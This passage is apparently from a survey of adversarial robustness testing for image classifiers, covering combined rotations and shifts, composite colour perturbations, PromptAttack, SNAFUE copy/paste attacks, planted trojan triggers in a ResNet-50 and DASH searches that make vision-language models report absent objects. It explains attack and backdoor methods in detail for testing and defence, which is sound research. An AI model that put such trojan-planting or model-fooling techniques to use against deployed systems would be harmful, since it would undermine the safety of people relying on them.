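Altering existing photographs avoids the shortage of examples. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search over shifts alone, rotations alone and both together, and the results limit how many images can fail only under a combination. All figures are for standard networks. The first four columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give the limits derived from them, in percentage points.

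| Dataset | Unmodified | Shifts | Rotations | Both | Need both, at least | Need both, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 | 35 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 | 0 | 22 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 | 0 | 14 |

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy falls by 9.5 points under shifts alone, 28.3 points under rotations alone and 73.3 points under both. Even if no digit fails under both shifts alone and rotations alone, the single changes explain only 37.8 points. The rest must come from digits that the network gets wrong only when they are both rotated and shifted:

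$$73.3 - 9.5 - 28.3 \approx 35 \text{ points}.$$

If some digits fail under either change by itself, the single changes explain fewer failures and the combination explains more. The upper limit comes from assuming as much of this overlap as possible. The single changes then explain only the 28.3 points from rotations, which leaves 45 points for the combination.

These limits assume that the combined grid contains every setting of the single grids, including no change. That seems safe, because each range is centred on zero and has an odd number of equally spaced values, so its middle value is zero.

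The calculation gives no useful lower limit for the other two datasets, because the separate falls add up to more than the combined fall. They total 94.4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with a combined fall of 89.8, and 46.5 points on ImageNet, compared with 44.5. The upper limits do show that rotation alone is enough for at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 photographs that fail in the combined search, and for about 70% of those on ImageNet.

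Training can change the share of failures that need both changes. After worst-of-ten training on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 8.3 points under shifts, 9.5 under rotations and 22.2 under both. At least 4.3 of those 22.2 points must come from photographs that the network misclassifies only when both changes are applied. Testing this network with one change at a time would therefore miss about a fifth of the remaining failures, and possibly more than half.

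Counting the failures directly avoids the need for limits and requires only a record of which images failed in each search. Engstrom and colleagues did this for all three datasets. They sorted the test images by whether shifts and rotations could each fool the network alone, only one of the two could, or it took a combination.

Such a count can include images where the rotation and shift together push part of the object out of the frame, though neither does so alone. *Lost in Translation* criticises earlier tests for not keeping the whole object in view and for adding artificial borders. It uses object outlines in ImageNet photographs to search only for rotations and shifts that keep the object complete. The problem should be small for MNIST, because its digits have an empty margin and their background matches the black used to fill the gaps.

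### Several mild changes in sequence

A search can also combine more than two kinds of change. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) apply up to five to the same photograph, one after another. They can shift the hue by any amount, multiply the saturation and the contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, change the brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees. They call the result a composite semantic perturbation.

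The order of the changes affects the result. Adding 0.2 to the brightness of a pixel at 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first and then adding gives 0.85. Five changes have 120 possible orders, so the search looks for a damaging order as well as damaging strengths.

For each change in turn, the search picks a random strength and adjusts it with ten gradient steps that raise the network's loss. It then revises the order of the changes. Because an order can't be adjusted in small steps, Hsiung and colleagues temporarily replace it with a table of weights. At each position in the sequence, the search blends the results of all five changes according to their weights, then uses the gradient to adjust the weights and raise the loss. It then assigns each change to one position. The search repeats the whole process for up to five rounds and stops as soon as the network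 makes an error.

The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.1% on ImageNet, as the researchers allowed more changes to the images. For comparison, the last column adds up the drops in accuracy that each change caused by itself.

| Changes allowed | Accuracy | Fall, in points | Sum of separate falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue | 50.9% | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 30.3 | 28.8 |
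| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4% | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 50.3 | 43.6 |
| All five | 21.1% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

With all five changes, accuracy falls by 7.1 points more than the sum of the separate falls. So for at least 7% of all the photographs, the search found a combination of changes that made the network fail but no single change that did. The difference is much larger on CIFAR-10, where the separate falls for a ResNet-50 add up to 26.3 points and the combined fall is 51.0, so at least 24.7 points come from combinations.

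These figures are less certain than the one for MNIST, where the researchers tried every setting on the grid. Gradient searches are poor at finding damaging rotations, so some photographs may fail under a single change that the search missed. The composite search also tries more versions of each photograph than a single-change search does.

Applying the five changes in chosen orders reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 21%, compared with 31% for random orders. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 44% with chosen orders and 60% with random ones.

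Adjusting the changes one at a time also helped. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all the strengths at once, the search fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 31% of the photographs the network had originally labelled correctly, compared with 54% for the usual one-at-a-time method. They think having more variables makes the search harder.

A grid with ten values for each of the five changes would have 100,000 settings for a single order of the changes. In a comparison with a fixed order, the gradient search used five random starts of ten steps for each change, or 250 steps in total, and fooled the network more often than the grids the researchers tried. For rotations and shifts, where the grid had fewer parameters to cover, grid search fooled the network more often than gradient search.

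Training against one kind of attack did not protect networks from combinations. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand small pixel changes scored 9.0% on ImageNet against the five changes, less than the ordinary network. A network trained on combinations that also included small pixel changes reached 38.9%, but its accuracy on unmodified photographs was 60.0%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

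Limiting each of the five changes separately doesn't guarantee that a combination of all five is mild. A person may recognise an object when it is slightly dark, slightly tilted or low in contrast, but struggle when it is all three. The hue shift can also change the correct label by itself, as with the lemon. An engineer who uses this search should have people label the combined images, not just examples of each change.

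### Repeating a change

In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) let the same change occur more than once in a sequence of up to eight steps. They divide the change's range among its repetitions to keep the total change similar. For example, two rotations of up to 5 degrees replace one of up to 10.

An evolutionary algorithm selects the sequence. It starts with 20 random sequences, creates new ones by recombining and altering them, and keeps those that best combine low accuracy with small differences from the original pixels. A further search replaces individual steps in one of the best sequences and tries longer versions of it. On CIFAR-10, this produced the sequence rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness.

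The researchers developed this sequence on one network and tested it on others. With the order fixed, it cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.6%, compared with 51.6% for the original sequence of five changes. When the search could also reorder the steps for each batch of images, accuracy was 15.7%, compared with 27.6%. The longer sequence also took less time, because it used one gradient step per change instead of two.

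Sun and colleagues suggest that the longer sequence of changes finds more failures mainly because the search draws a new random starting strength each time a change occurs, which makes it less likely to get stuck at a poor one. In a test with rotation only, on a network trained to resist attacks, one rotation reduced accuracy to 61.6% and three smaller ones reduced it to 60.3%. The improvement is small, but it came without combining different kinds of change. The better results of the longer sequence are therefore mostly evidence that the earlier search missed failures, rather than that many failures need seven changes.

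### Covering every pair of settings

The searches by Hsiung and Sun need a gradient for every change. A 3DB user may want to vary properties that have none, such as the background or the object's material. With ten controls and five settings for each, there are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 possible scenes. At 15 seconds per picture, one machine would take more than four and a half years to render them all. But the number of pairs of settings, such as a certain zoom with a certain background, is only

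$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125.$$

Each scene contains 45 of these pairs, one for each pair of controls, so a fairly small number of scenes can include every pair. Choosing scenes this way is called pairwise coverage, a form of combinatorial testing. The table shows a small example with three controls and two settings each.

| Scene | Light | Place | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
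| 1 | Day | Field | Near |
| 2 | Day | Beach | Far |
| 3 | Night | Field | Far |
| 4 | Night | Beach | Near |

These four of the eight possible scenes contain all 12 pairs of settings. If a classifier always fails on beaches at night, it will fail on scene 4. If it fails only on distant objects on beaches at night, it will pass all four scenes, because none of them combines those three settings.

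Covering every pair of settings for the ten controls takes at least 25 scenes, because any two controls have 25 pairs of settings between them. The real minimum is somewhat higher. Random scenes are a reasonable alternative. A hundred would miss about 19 of the 1,125 pairs on average, and two hundred would usually miss none.

When a model fails on a scene, the engineer has to find out which settings matter. One way is to reset one control at a time to a harmless setting, leaving the others unchanged. If the error disappears, the failure depends on that control's original setting. With ten controls this takes only ten more scenes, and the same check works for a sequence of colour changes. It can mislead if a scene has two separate causes of error, because the error remains when only one is removed.

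Pairwise coverage can also miss pairs that cause errors only some of the time. It tests each pair at least once, which is enough if the pair always causes an error. But if the pair causes an error only 30% of the time, one picture will probably not show it, so each scene needs several pictures with different poses or other random details.

### An orange minivan in the snow

Metzen and colleagues use combinatorial testing with an image generator. In their method, PromptAttack, a person lists the properties to vary and the possible values of each. The program puts these values into a sentence template, generates images from the completed sentences and runs the classifier on them.

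For minivans, the researchers chose 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, including neutral values that leave a property unspecified. These combine into 18,720 subgroups. They used three-way coverage, which includes every combination of values for any three properties. This required 1,230 subgroups, close to the minimum of 1,170 (the number of combinations of background, colour and weather). With 16 pictures for each subgroup, they needed 19,680 pictures instead of almost 300,000.

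They then ranked the subgroups by the probability that each of five ImageNet classifiers gave to a particular wrong label, such as "snowplow". They used the median probability across each subgroup's 16 pictures, so that a few badly drawn ones would have little effect.

For three of the classifiers, the subgroup that looked most like a snowplow was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, consistently recognised rear views of minivans when Metzen and colleagues changed only one of size, colour, weather or background. When they changed all four, it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures "snowplow". They suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans and more often appear in front of snowy forests, while a rear view hides the absence of a plough at the front.

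This is good evidence of a combination failure, but it doesn't show that all the changes are necessary, since two or three might be enough. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in the classifiers' answers came from each set of properties. For "snowplow", they needed at least three properties to explain most of the variation. For "police van", the combination of background and colour explained a lot of it.

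The chance of finding a failure also depends on how many properties it involves. Three-way coverage always includes any failure that depends on three values. If a failure depends on an exact value for each of the five properties, the chance that its subgroup is among the 1,230 is about 7%.

Naming the properties in the request also matters. In a separate test, Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures of cars and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. With the plain request "An image of a car", the rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When they asked for each combination equally often, every one made up at least 0.5%. Wiles and colleagues had missed the Persian cats in snow for the same reason.

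The researchers also planted combination failures to check that PromptAttack could find them. They built a classifier from CLIP to distinguish cars from trucks, then altered it so that it tended to label cars as trucks when they matched a chosen colour, background and type all at once. In 20 tests, with at least 16 pictures per subgroup, the planted combination ranked at or very near the top. The tests covered all 100 combinations, so they support the ranking method but don't measure the risk of leaving subgroups out.

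### Are the minivans really minivans?

Metzen and colleagues argue against the possibility that the generator drew some snowplows by mistake, by comparing two classifiers on the same pictures. VGG16 labelled 25% of them "snowplow", while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. If a quarter of the pictures had shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B should have recognised more of them.

However, the pictures didn't always match the description. Many of the supposed rear views also showed the side of the minivan. The request for another subgroup described minivans in front of people, but the pictures often had no people in them. An engineer who reads only the request may therefore misidentify the cause of a failure.

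The researchers also used CLIP to search LAION-5B for real photographs of small orange minivans in front of snowy forests, and picked the 16 best matches by hand. The classifiers labelled between 6 and 8 of them "snowplow", so the failure isn't limited to generated pictures. However, ConvNeXt-B made this mistake on 6 of the 16 photographs (38%) but only 1% of the generated pictures. The photographs may have been harder, or some of the vehicles may have looked more like snowplows. Testing photographs of minivans that differ from the description in only one respect would help to settle this, by showing whether the error still needs the whole combination.

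## Combining natural images by copying and pasting

Metzen and colleagues could find the orange minivan in the snow only because its colour and background were already on a list. Pasting one photograph into another needs no such list, because any picture can be pasted in. With 265,457 small pictures to paste into ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, there are about 13 billion possible pairs.

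In 2022, Casper and colleagues presented SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), a program that looks for copy/paste attacks among such pairs. They offered it as a way to overcome two limits they saw in earlier work, the fixed dataset and the fixed set of image changes. It overcomes the first only partly, because it can combine things that no photograph in its collection shows together but can't find a failure caused by an object that none of its pictures contain. Its only image change is pasting a square, though the square can show almost anything.

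### A traffic light next to a bee

SNAFUE automates a procedure that people used to carry out by hand. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted to know what would make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. They used an image generator, BigGAN, to produce a square patch, and adjusted the generator's internal numbers by an amount δ to minimise

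$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]+L_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $A$ applies a random transformation $t$ to the patch and pastes it into a photograph $x$ at a random place $l$, and $C$ is the classifier. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier gives the target label, "fly". The last term discourages grainy patterns. The average runs over many photographs, places and transformations, so the patch has to work on bees in general.

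The researchers call these patches robust feature-level adversaries. Adjusting pixels directly tends to produce fine patterns that nobody can describe, but the generator's patches contain recognisable shapes. The patches for bees and flies contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original "bee" with 55% confidence and labelled the new picture "fly" with 97% confidence.

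A synthetic patch may work through hidden patterns that accompany the circles, rather than through the circles themselves. A photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain those patterns, so it is a useful check. But the examples in the 2021 paper are only a proof of concept. For most attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches and showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the attack had the largest effect.

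### How SNAFUE chooses a patch

SNAFUE replaces the guess about traffic lights with a measurement. Suppose we want a ResNet-18 to label envelopes as cartons. The program first trains 30 synthetic patches and keeps the ten that work best. A second classifier helps keep the patches from looking like cartons.

The program then runs these ten patches and all the natural ones through the ResNet-18, and records the activations in the layer just before the labels. This gives every patch an embedding. It compares the embedding $u$ of each natural patch with the embedding $v$ of each synthetic patch by cosine similarity,

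$$\frac{u\cdot(w\odot v)}{|u|\;|w\odot v|},\qquad w_j=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $j$-th number across the ten synthetic patches. A number that averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one that varies by more than its mean gets no weight. The ranking therefore depends on what the synthetic patches have in common. Casper and colleagues also scale each synthetic embedding by how well its patch works, but cosine similarity ignores scale, so as described this step only removes the weakest patch.

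The program then discards any natural patch if "carton" is among the network's ten most likely labels for the patch alone. It takes the 300 most similar patches from those left, pastes each at random places into the 50 validation photographs of envelopes, and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in "carton". Each pasted patch covers about 15% of the photograph.

Trying every natural patch on 50 images of envelopes would take 13.3 million classifications. SNAFUE embeds the whole collection once and reuses the result for every attack. Each attack then needs about 61,000 pastes to train the synthetic patches and 15,000 to screen the natural ones, roughly 170 times fewer than trying every patch.

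The real saving is smaller, because a training paste takes more compute than a plain classification. The program also has to compute gradients through the network and the generator. In addition, one exhaustive run on envelopes would give the scores for every target class at once, while SNAFUE has to train new patches for each target. For five targets per source class, SNAFUE needs about 35 times fewer pastes than the exhaustive run. But Casper and colleagues found that four synthetic patches worked about as well as 64, so they could have skipped most of the training.

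### Results for similar and dissimilar classes

They first used SNAFUE to repeat all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, three from each of three earlier papers. It found working patches every time, usually with features like those the earlier researchers had identified, and also found some new features.

For a broader search, they took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes the network most confused it with as targets. They made ten patches for each of these 5,000 attacks, or 50,000 in total. A patch's success rate is the share of source photographs that the network labels as the target class with the patch pasted in, minus the share it labels that way without the patch. The table shows how many patches had a success rate of at least 50%.

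| Patches | At least 50% successful |
| --- | --- |
| Similar classes, all 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, the best patch of each attack | 19% |
| Control patches cut from target-class photographs | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all 1,000 | 0.1% |

Each attack was between classes that the network already confused, and had 500 combinations of patch and photograph to try. This made success easier, and at least one combination worked in all but one of the 5,000 attacks.

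The last row concerns classes that have little in common. Casper and colleagues chose ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related objects as targets, because a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill someone. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the clothing photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did, even though they were chosen for their similarity to the synthetic ones in the network's embedding. Perhaps the collection didn't contain the right pictures, or perhaps the synthetic patches depend on patterns that ordinary photographs don't have. Casper and colleagues leave open whether this is a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general.

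### What the control shows

The control patches came from the centres of photographs of the target class, so for the envelope attack they would be pieces of cartons. Casper and colleagues screened them at the same ratio as SNAFUE's patches. "Carton" is hardly a mistake for a picture that contains both an envelope and part of a carton, so the control measures how often adding the target object changes the label. SNAFUE's patches changed the label about two thirds as often, even though its filter is meant to exclude pictures of the target.

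However, the control does not measure how often randomly chosen patches would succeed. To learn what the similarity ranking contributes, one would have to draw 300 random patches that pass the filter, screen them in the same way and count the successes. The ranking would add little if 5% succeeded, but a great deal if only 0.5% did. Casper and colleagues report that the final patches get better as the program screens more candidates, so at least some of the success comes from the screening.

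The control also doesn't rule out that a patch works by covering something up. A square covering 15% of a photocopier could hide the part that distinguishes it from a printer. Pasting a plain grey square of the same size would test for this.

The 2021 paper suggests that pasting one photograph into another is not enough by itself to make a network predict the pasted class. When Casper and colleagues pasted small photographs of a randomly chosen class into other photographs, the ResNet-50's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. The patches covered a sixteenth of the picture, and the researchers had not screened them or chosen similar classes. These three differences probably explain the higher success in the later control.

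### A combination or a recognised object

The cat on the envelope seems to meet the basic test for a combination failure. The network usually doesn't call an envelope a carton, and the filter has removed pictures of cats that the network would readily call cartons. But the network already tends to confuse envelopes with cartons, so the cat may only have to add a little evidence. Casper and colleagues attribute this attack to bias in the dataset, presumably because cats like to sit in boxes. Counting the cats in the training photographs of cartons would be a simple check.

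In other attacks, the network seems to recognise the pasted object, or nearly so. SNAFUE found patches that turn hippopotamuses into "Indian elephant", but these patches show African elephants, which the filter failed to remove. The network has confused two kinds of elephant and labelled the pasted animal instead of the original one, an error that has little to do with hippopotamuses. Red cars that lead to "fiddler crab" are harder to classify. The effect may depend on combining the car with the source photograph, or the network may mistake the car for a crab wherever it appears. Pasting the same car into photographs of many unrelated classes would show which explanation is right.

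Some sets of patches are impossible to interpret. The patches that change the model's answer from redbone to vizsla, both reddish-brown dog breeds, have brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, and any of these could be responsible. Casper and colleagues tried to automate the interpretation by captioning the patches with one model and summarising the captions with ChatGPT. This worked for the cats, but for the patches of black-and-white birds that make the model answer "killer whale", the summary mentioned only birds, not their colouring.

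A later test, in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), deals with the elephant problem in its design. It uses an image generator to edit a photograph, adding objects associated with another class. For example, it adds a birdcage, a nest, a feather and a bird feeder to a picture of a dog. It excludes any picture where the additions hide the dog or where an object of another class, such as a bird, appears, so a model that answers "bird" can't have recognised a bird in the picture.

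Unmodified photographs contain such cases too. *NatADiff* (2025) examines a school bus from ImageNet-A that a ResNet-50 labels "snowplow". A heatmap of the pixels that push the network towards that label highlights the bus and the snowbanks beside it, which suggests that the network associates vehicles next to snowbanks with snowplows. But heatmaps are weak evidence. In 2023, Casper and colleagues trained a network to react to a patch, then tested how well 16 methods of this general kind could locate the patch in pictures. Most hardly beat a simple edge detector. Removing the snowbanks from the photograph would be a better test.

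### Natural parts and an unnatural whole

A copy/paste attack combines two photographs into an image that is not itself a photograph, so part of the network's error could come from the square edges of the patch or the background inside it.

The obvious check is to arrange the real objects and photograph them, as Leclerc and colleagues did with their rendered scenes. The closest test in the work on pasting used synthetic patches. In 2021, Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 patches and photographed each next to nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, and the patches kept more than half of their effect. So a patch can still work when printed and photographed, but the experiment didn't test whether a real object in its place would have the same effect.

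Pasted images are sometimes realistic inputs. For example, people overlay forbidden images with other pictures to get them past a platform's filter. A company that runs such a filter has good reason to search for copy/paste attacks, including those that leave hard edges.

### Twelve planted triggers

Like the researchers who tested slice discovery methods, Casper and colleagues planted failures to see what SNAFUE and similar tools would miss. In 2023, they put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberate flaw that makes a network give a chosen wrong label whenever a certain trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley. Four were styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain, which changed the look of the whole picture. The other four were objects that already appeared in the photographs, such as a fork, which made the network label the picture "cicada".

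Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans. For every relabelled wallet, the researchers added a star to another training picture and kept its label, so that the network would learn the combination and not the star alone.

They compared nine methods of producing pictures that reveal a trigger, including SNAFUE and two versions of the feature-level patches. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. A tenth group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

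SNAFUE and the feature-level patches were among the best methods, but *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that people found the right answer at most 49% of the time, with all nine methods together. No method recovered the style triggers. This is unsurprising for SNAFUE, because pasting a square into a picture can't make the whole picture look like wood grain.

Real use would probably be harder than this test, because planted triggers cause unusually strong reactions and an engineer has no list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues also suspect that people sometimes picked the right option from useless pictures because random noise happened to resemble it more than the others.

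Another experiment tested SNAFUE without people. The researchers added the four planted patches to its collection, and SNAFUE returned the right one in only two of four cases. Each patch caused the planted error in at least 92% of pictures, so the final screening should have kept any that reached it. The ranking or the filter must have removed the other two. It was plausibly the filter, since two of the triggers worked in any picture and the network may have given them the target label even when they were shown alone.

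*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test by outsiders. The organisers had planted four more triggers in the same network and kept them secret. One entrant, using SNAFUE, identified one of them.

| Secret trigger | Wrong label it causes | Guess using SNAFUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoon | Lawn mower | Spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | Barrel |
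| Chair | Coho salmon | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | Boxing gloves |

Two of the wrong guesses make sense, because a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags. SNAFUE may have found real associations in the network other than the planted ones, and an engineer might want to know about them.

Two other entries identified all four triggers. One fine-tuned an image generator to produce patches and set a new record on the original 12 triggers. The other, TextCAVs, measured how strongly concepts named in words affect each label. Both compared the network with one that had no trojans, which helps separate planted associations from ordinary ones. An engineer looking for natural failures has no clean version for comparison. Style triggers remained hard to find.

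### Later searches without pasted squares

*Adversarial Doodles* (2023) calls the copy/paste work the closest to its own goal, but it searches for simple drawings that fool a classifier even when a person draws them by hand.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, kept SNAFUE's main idea, which is to synthesise a picture that causes the error and then look for real ones like it. Their targets are vision-language models that claim to see an object that isn't there. For a dam, say, they adjust the input $C$ of an image generator to minimise

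$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{Yes}\mid q(C))-\log\big(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{dam}\mid q(C))\big),$$

where $q(C)$ is the generated picture. The first term is low when the model answers "yes" to the question whether a dam is visible. The second is low when a separate object detector finds no dam, so the search can't succeed by drawing one. This does the job of SNAFUE's filter during the search itself.

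The program then retrieves similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a web collection of billions of images, and keeps those for which the model outputs "yes" but the detector does not find the object. For each of these, it retrieves 50 more similar images to check whether the error recurs. SNAFUE has no such check on new images. Across three models and 380 objects, the searches found over 19,000 groups containing 950,000 images. For example, one model output "yes" for dams on images of cartoon frogs, and another did so for leopards on images of beads.

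For one of the models, PaliGemma, a search that started from optimised pictures found 221,700 images, while one that started from a language model's descriptions alone found 99,300. When people checked a sample from the larger set, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear. The share of the errors that also occurred in other models ranged from 11% to 60%, depending on the model. On a hard test set built from the findings, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 23% of the pictures without it. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

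Another approach blends the change into the source photograph. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) have a multimodal language model propose edits in words and an image editor carry them out, using only the classifier's outputs to guide the search. They report that an edit found on one photograph can work on others of the same class, and in some cases on other networks. SNAFUE also looks for patches that work across a class, but its pasted patches have square edges that could explain the error, while blended edits do not.

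## Whether naturalness must be given up for reach

SNAFUE can test pairings that no photograph shows, but its test images are composites. Rendered mugs and edited dog sleds aren't photographs either, which suggests that anyone who wants to search beyond existing photographs has to accept less natural images. The argument has five steps:

1. Collected images are natural.
2. A collection contains only what somebody collected.
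3. Modifying images produces images that the collection lacks.
4. Modified images are less natural.
5. So a searcher who wants more reach has to give up naturalness.

### Which sense of "natural" the argument needs

If "natural" means an unmodified photograph, the first step holds for a carefully reviewed set such as ImageNet-A, but not for everything on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images. If "natural" means likely to occur in use, the first step is weaker still. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) points out that large datasets draw on sites such as Flickr, where people post the pictures they want others to see. Chairs in such pictures usually stand upright in the expected room, but a household robot's camera would see many chairs that nobody would have bothered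 to photograph.

The second step is true of any given collection, but the searcher may be able to collect more, so the conclusion follows only if the collection is fixed.

The third step is also true, but reach can't be measured on a single scale. A search over rotations covers tilts that are missing from a test set, but it can't produce a missing breed of dog.

Modified images are by definition less natural in the strictest sense, but whether they are less typical of images seen in use depends on the modification. Phones produce tilted, blurred and compressed pictures every day, so a photograph with artificial blur may be more likely in use than a sharp one. A tester can also choose changes to suit the job, as *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) did for six fields, including medical diagnosis and manufacturing. It compared three models that match images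 with text. ALIGN was the most accurate on clean images, so somebody who tested only those would have chosen it, but a little noise brought it close to guessing in the test on recognising people. CLIP was the steadiest overall.

The argument therefore holds for a fixed collection and the strictest sense of "natural", where it is nearly true by definition. Engineers usually care more about what is likely to occur in use, so they mainly need to know whether a model's behaviour on modified images predicts its behaviour on ordinary ones.

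### ImageNet-C

The best-known test with modified images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

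Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of photographs that the network gets wrong at severity $s$. The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so corruption removed much of its advantage.

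ImageNet-C measures average rather than worst-case performance, and Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that they considered common in real images. But its score weights frosted-glass blur and JPEG compression equally, though compression is surely far more common.

### Robustness that does not carry over

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that such tests can mislead. It evaluates 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 intended to be more robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The modified images covered pictures repainted by style transfer, attacks that change each pixel slightly, and 38 versions of common corruptions. Seven other tests used unmodified images, among them ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected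 by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's test set.

A network that is better on ImageNet is usually better on new photographs too, and this alone could make it look more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to the ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on ImageNet. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

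$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 68% on the new photographs, and those with 85% usually score 74%. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet and 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 points. One that scores 85% and 73% has an effective robustness of −1 point, although it does better than the first network on both sets.

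They then checked whether networks that were robust to modified images also had high effective robustness on unmodified ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means none.

| Unmodified images | Corruptions | Small pixel attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
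| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Performance on corrupted images was of some use for predicting robustness on video frames, where the correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation between networks. It was of almost no use for ObjectNet, where the correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6%.

Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on the new photographs. Only training on more data helped on several test sets, and it did not help reliably. The best network trained this way reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

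### What the low correlations leave open

The study is evidence against the idea that a corruption score measures robustness that carries over to any new photographs. It doesn't test whether a network that fails in simulated fog also fails in real fog. ObjectNet consists of household objects photographed indoors, so coping with fog doesn't help a network there. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that particular modifications may predict particular natural failures, and they say their results are no reason to stop studying modified images.

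There was also little to predict on ImageNetV2. Even the notable exceptions among the more accurate networks were only one or two points above the curve, and noise can easily hide differences that small.

Robustness does carry over in some cases. ImageNet-R is a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. A network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that train on altered photographs, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. This may be because renditions differ from photographs in texture and style, which such training varies.

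In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated conditions with real ones. They used models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car, all trained on a set of street photographs called Cityscapes. They tested the models on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 corruptions at medium severity, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

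| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

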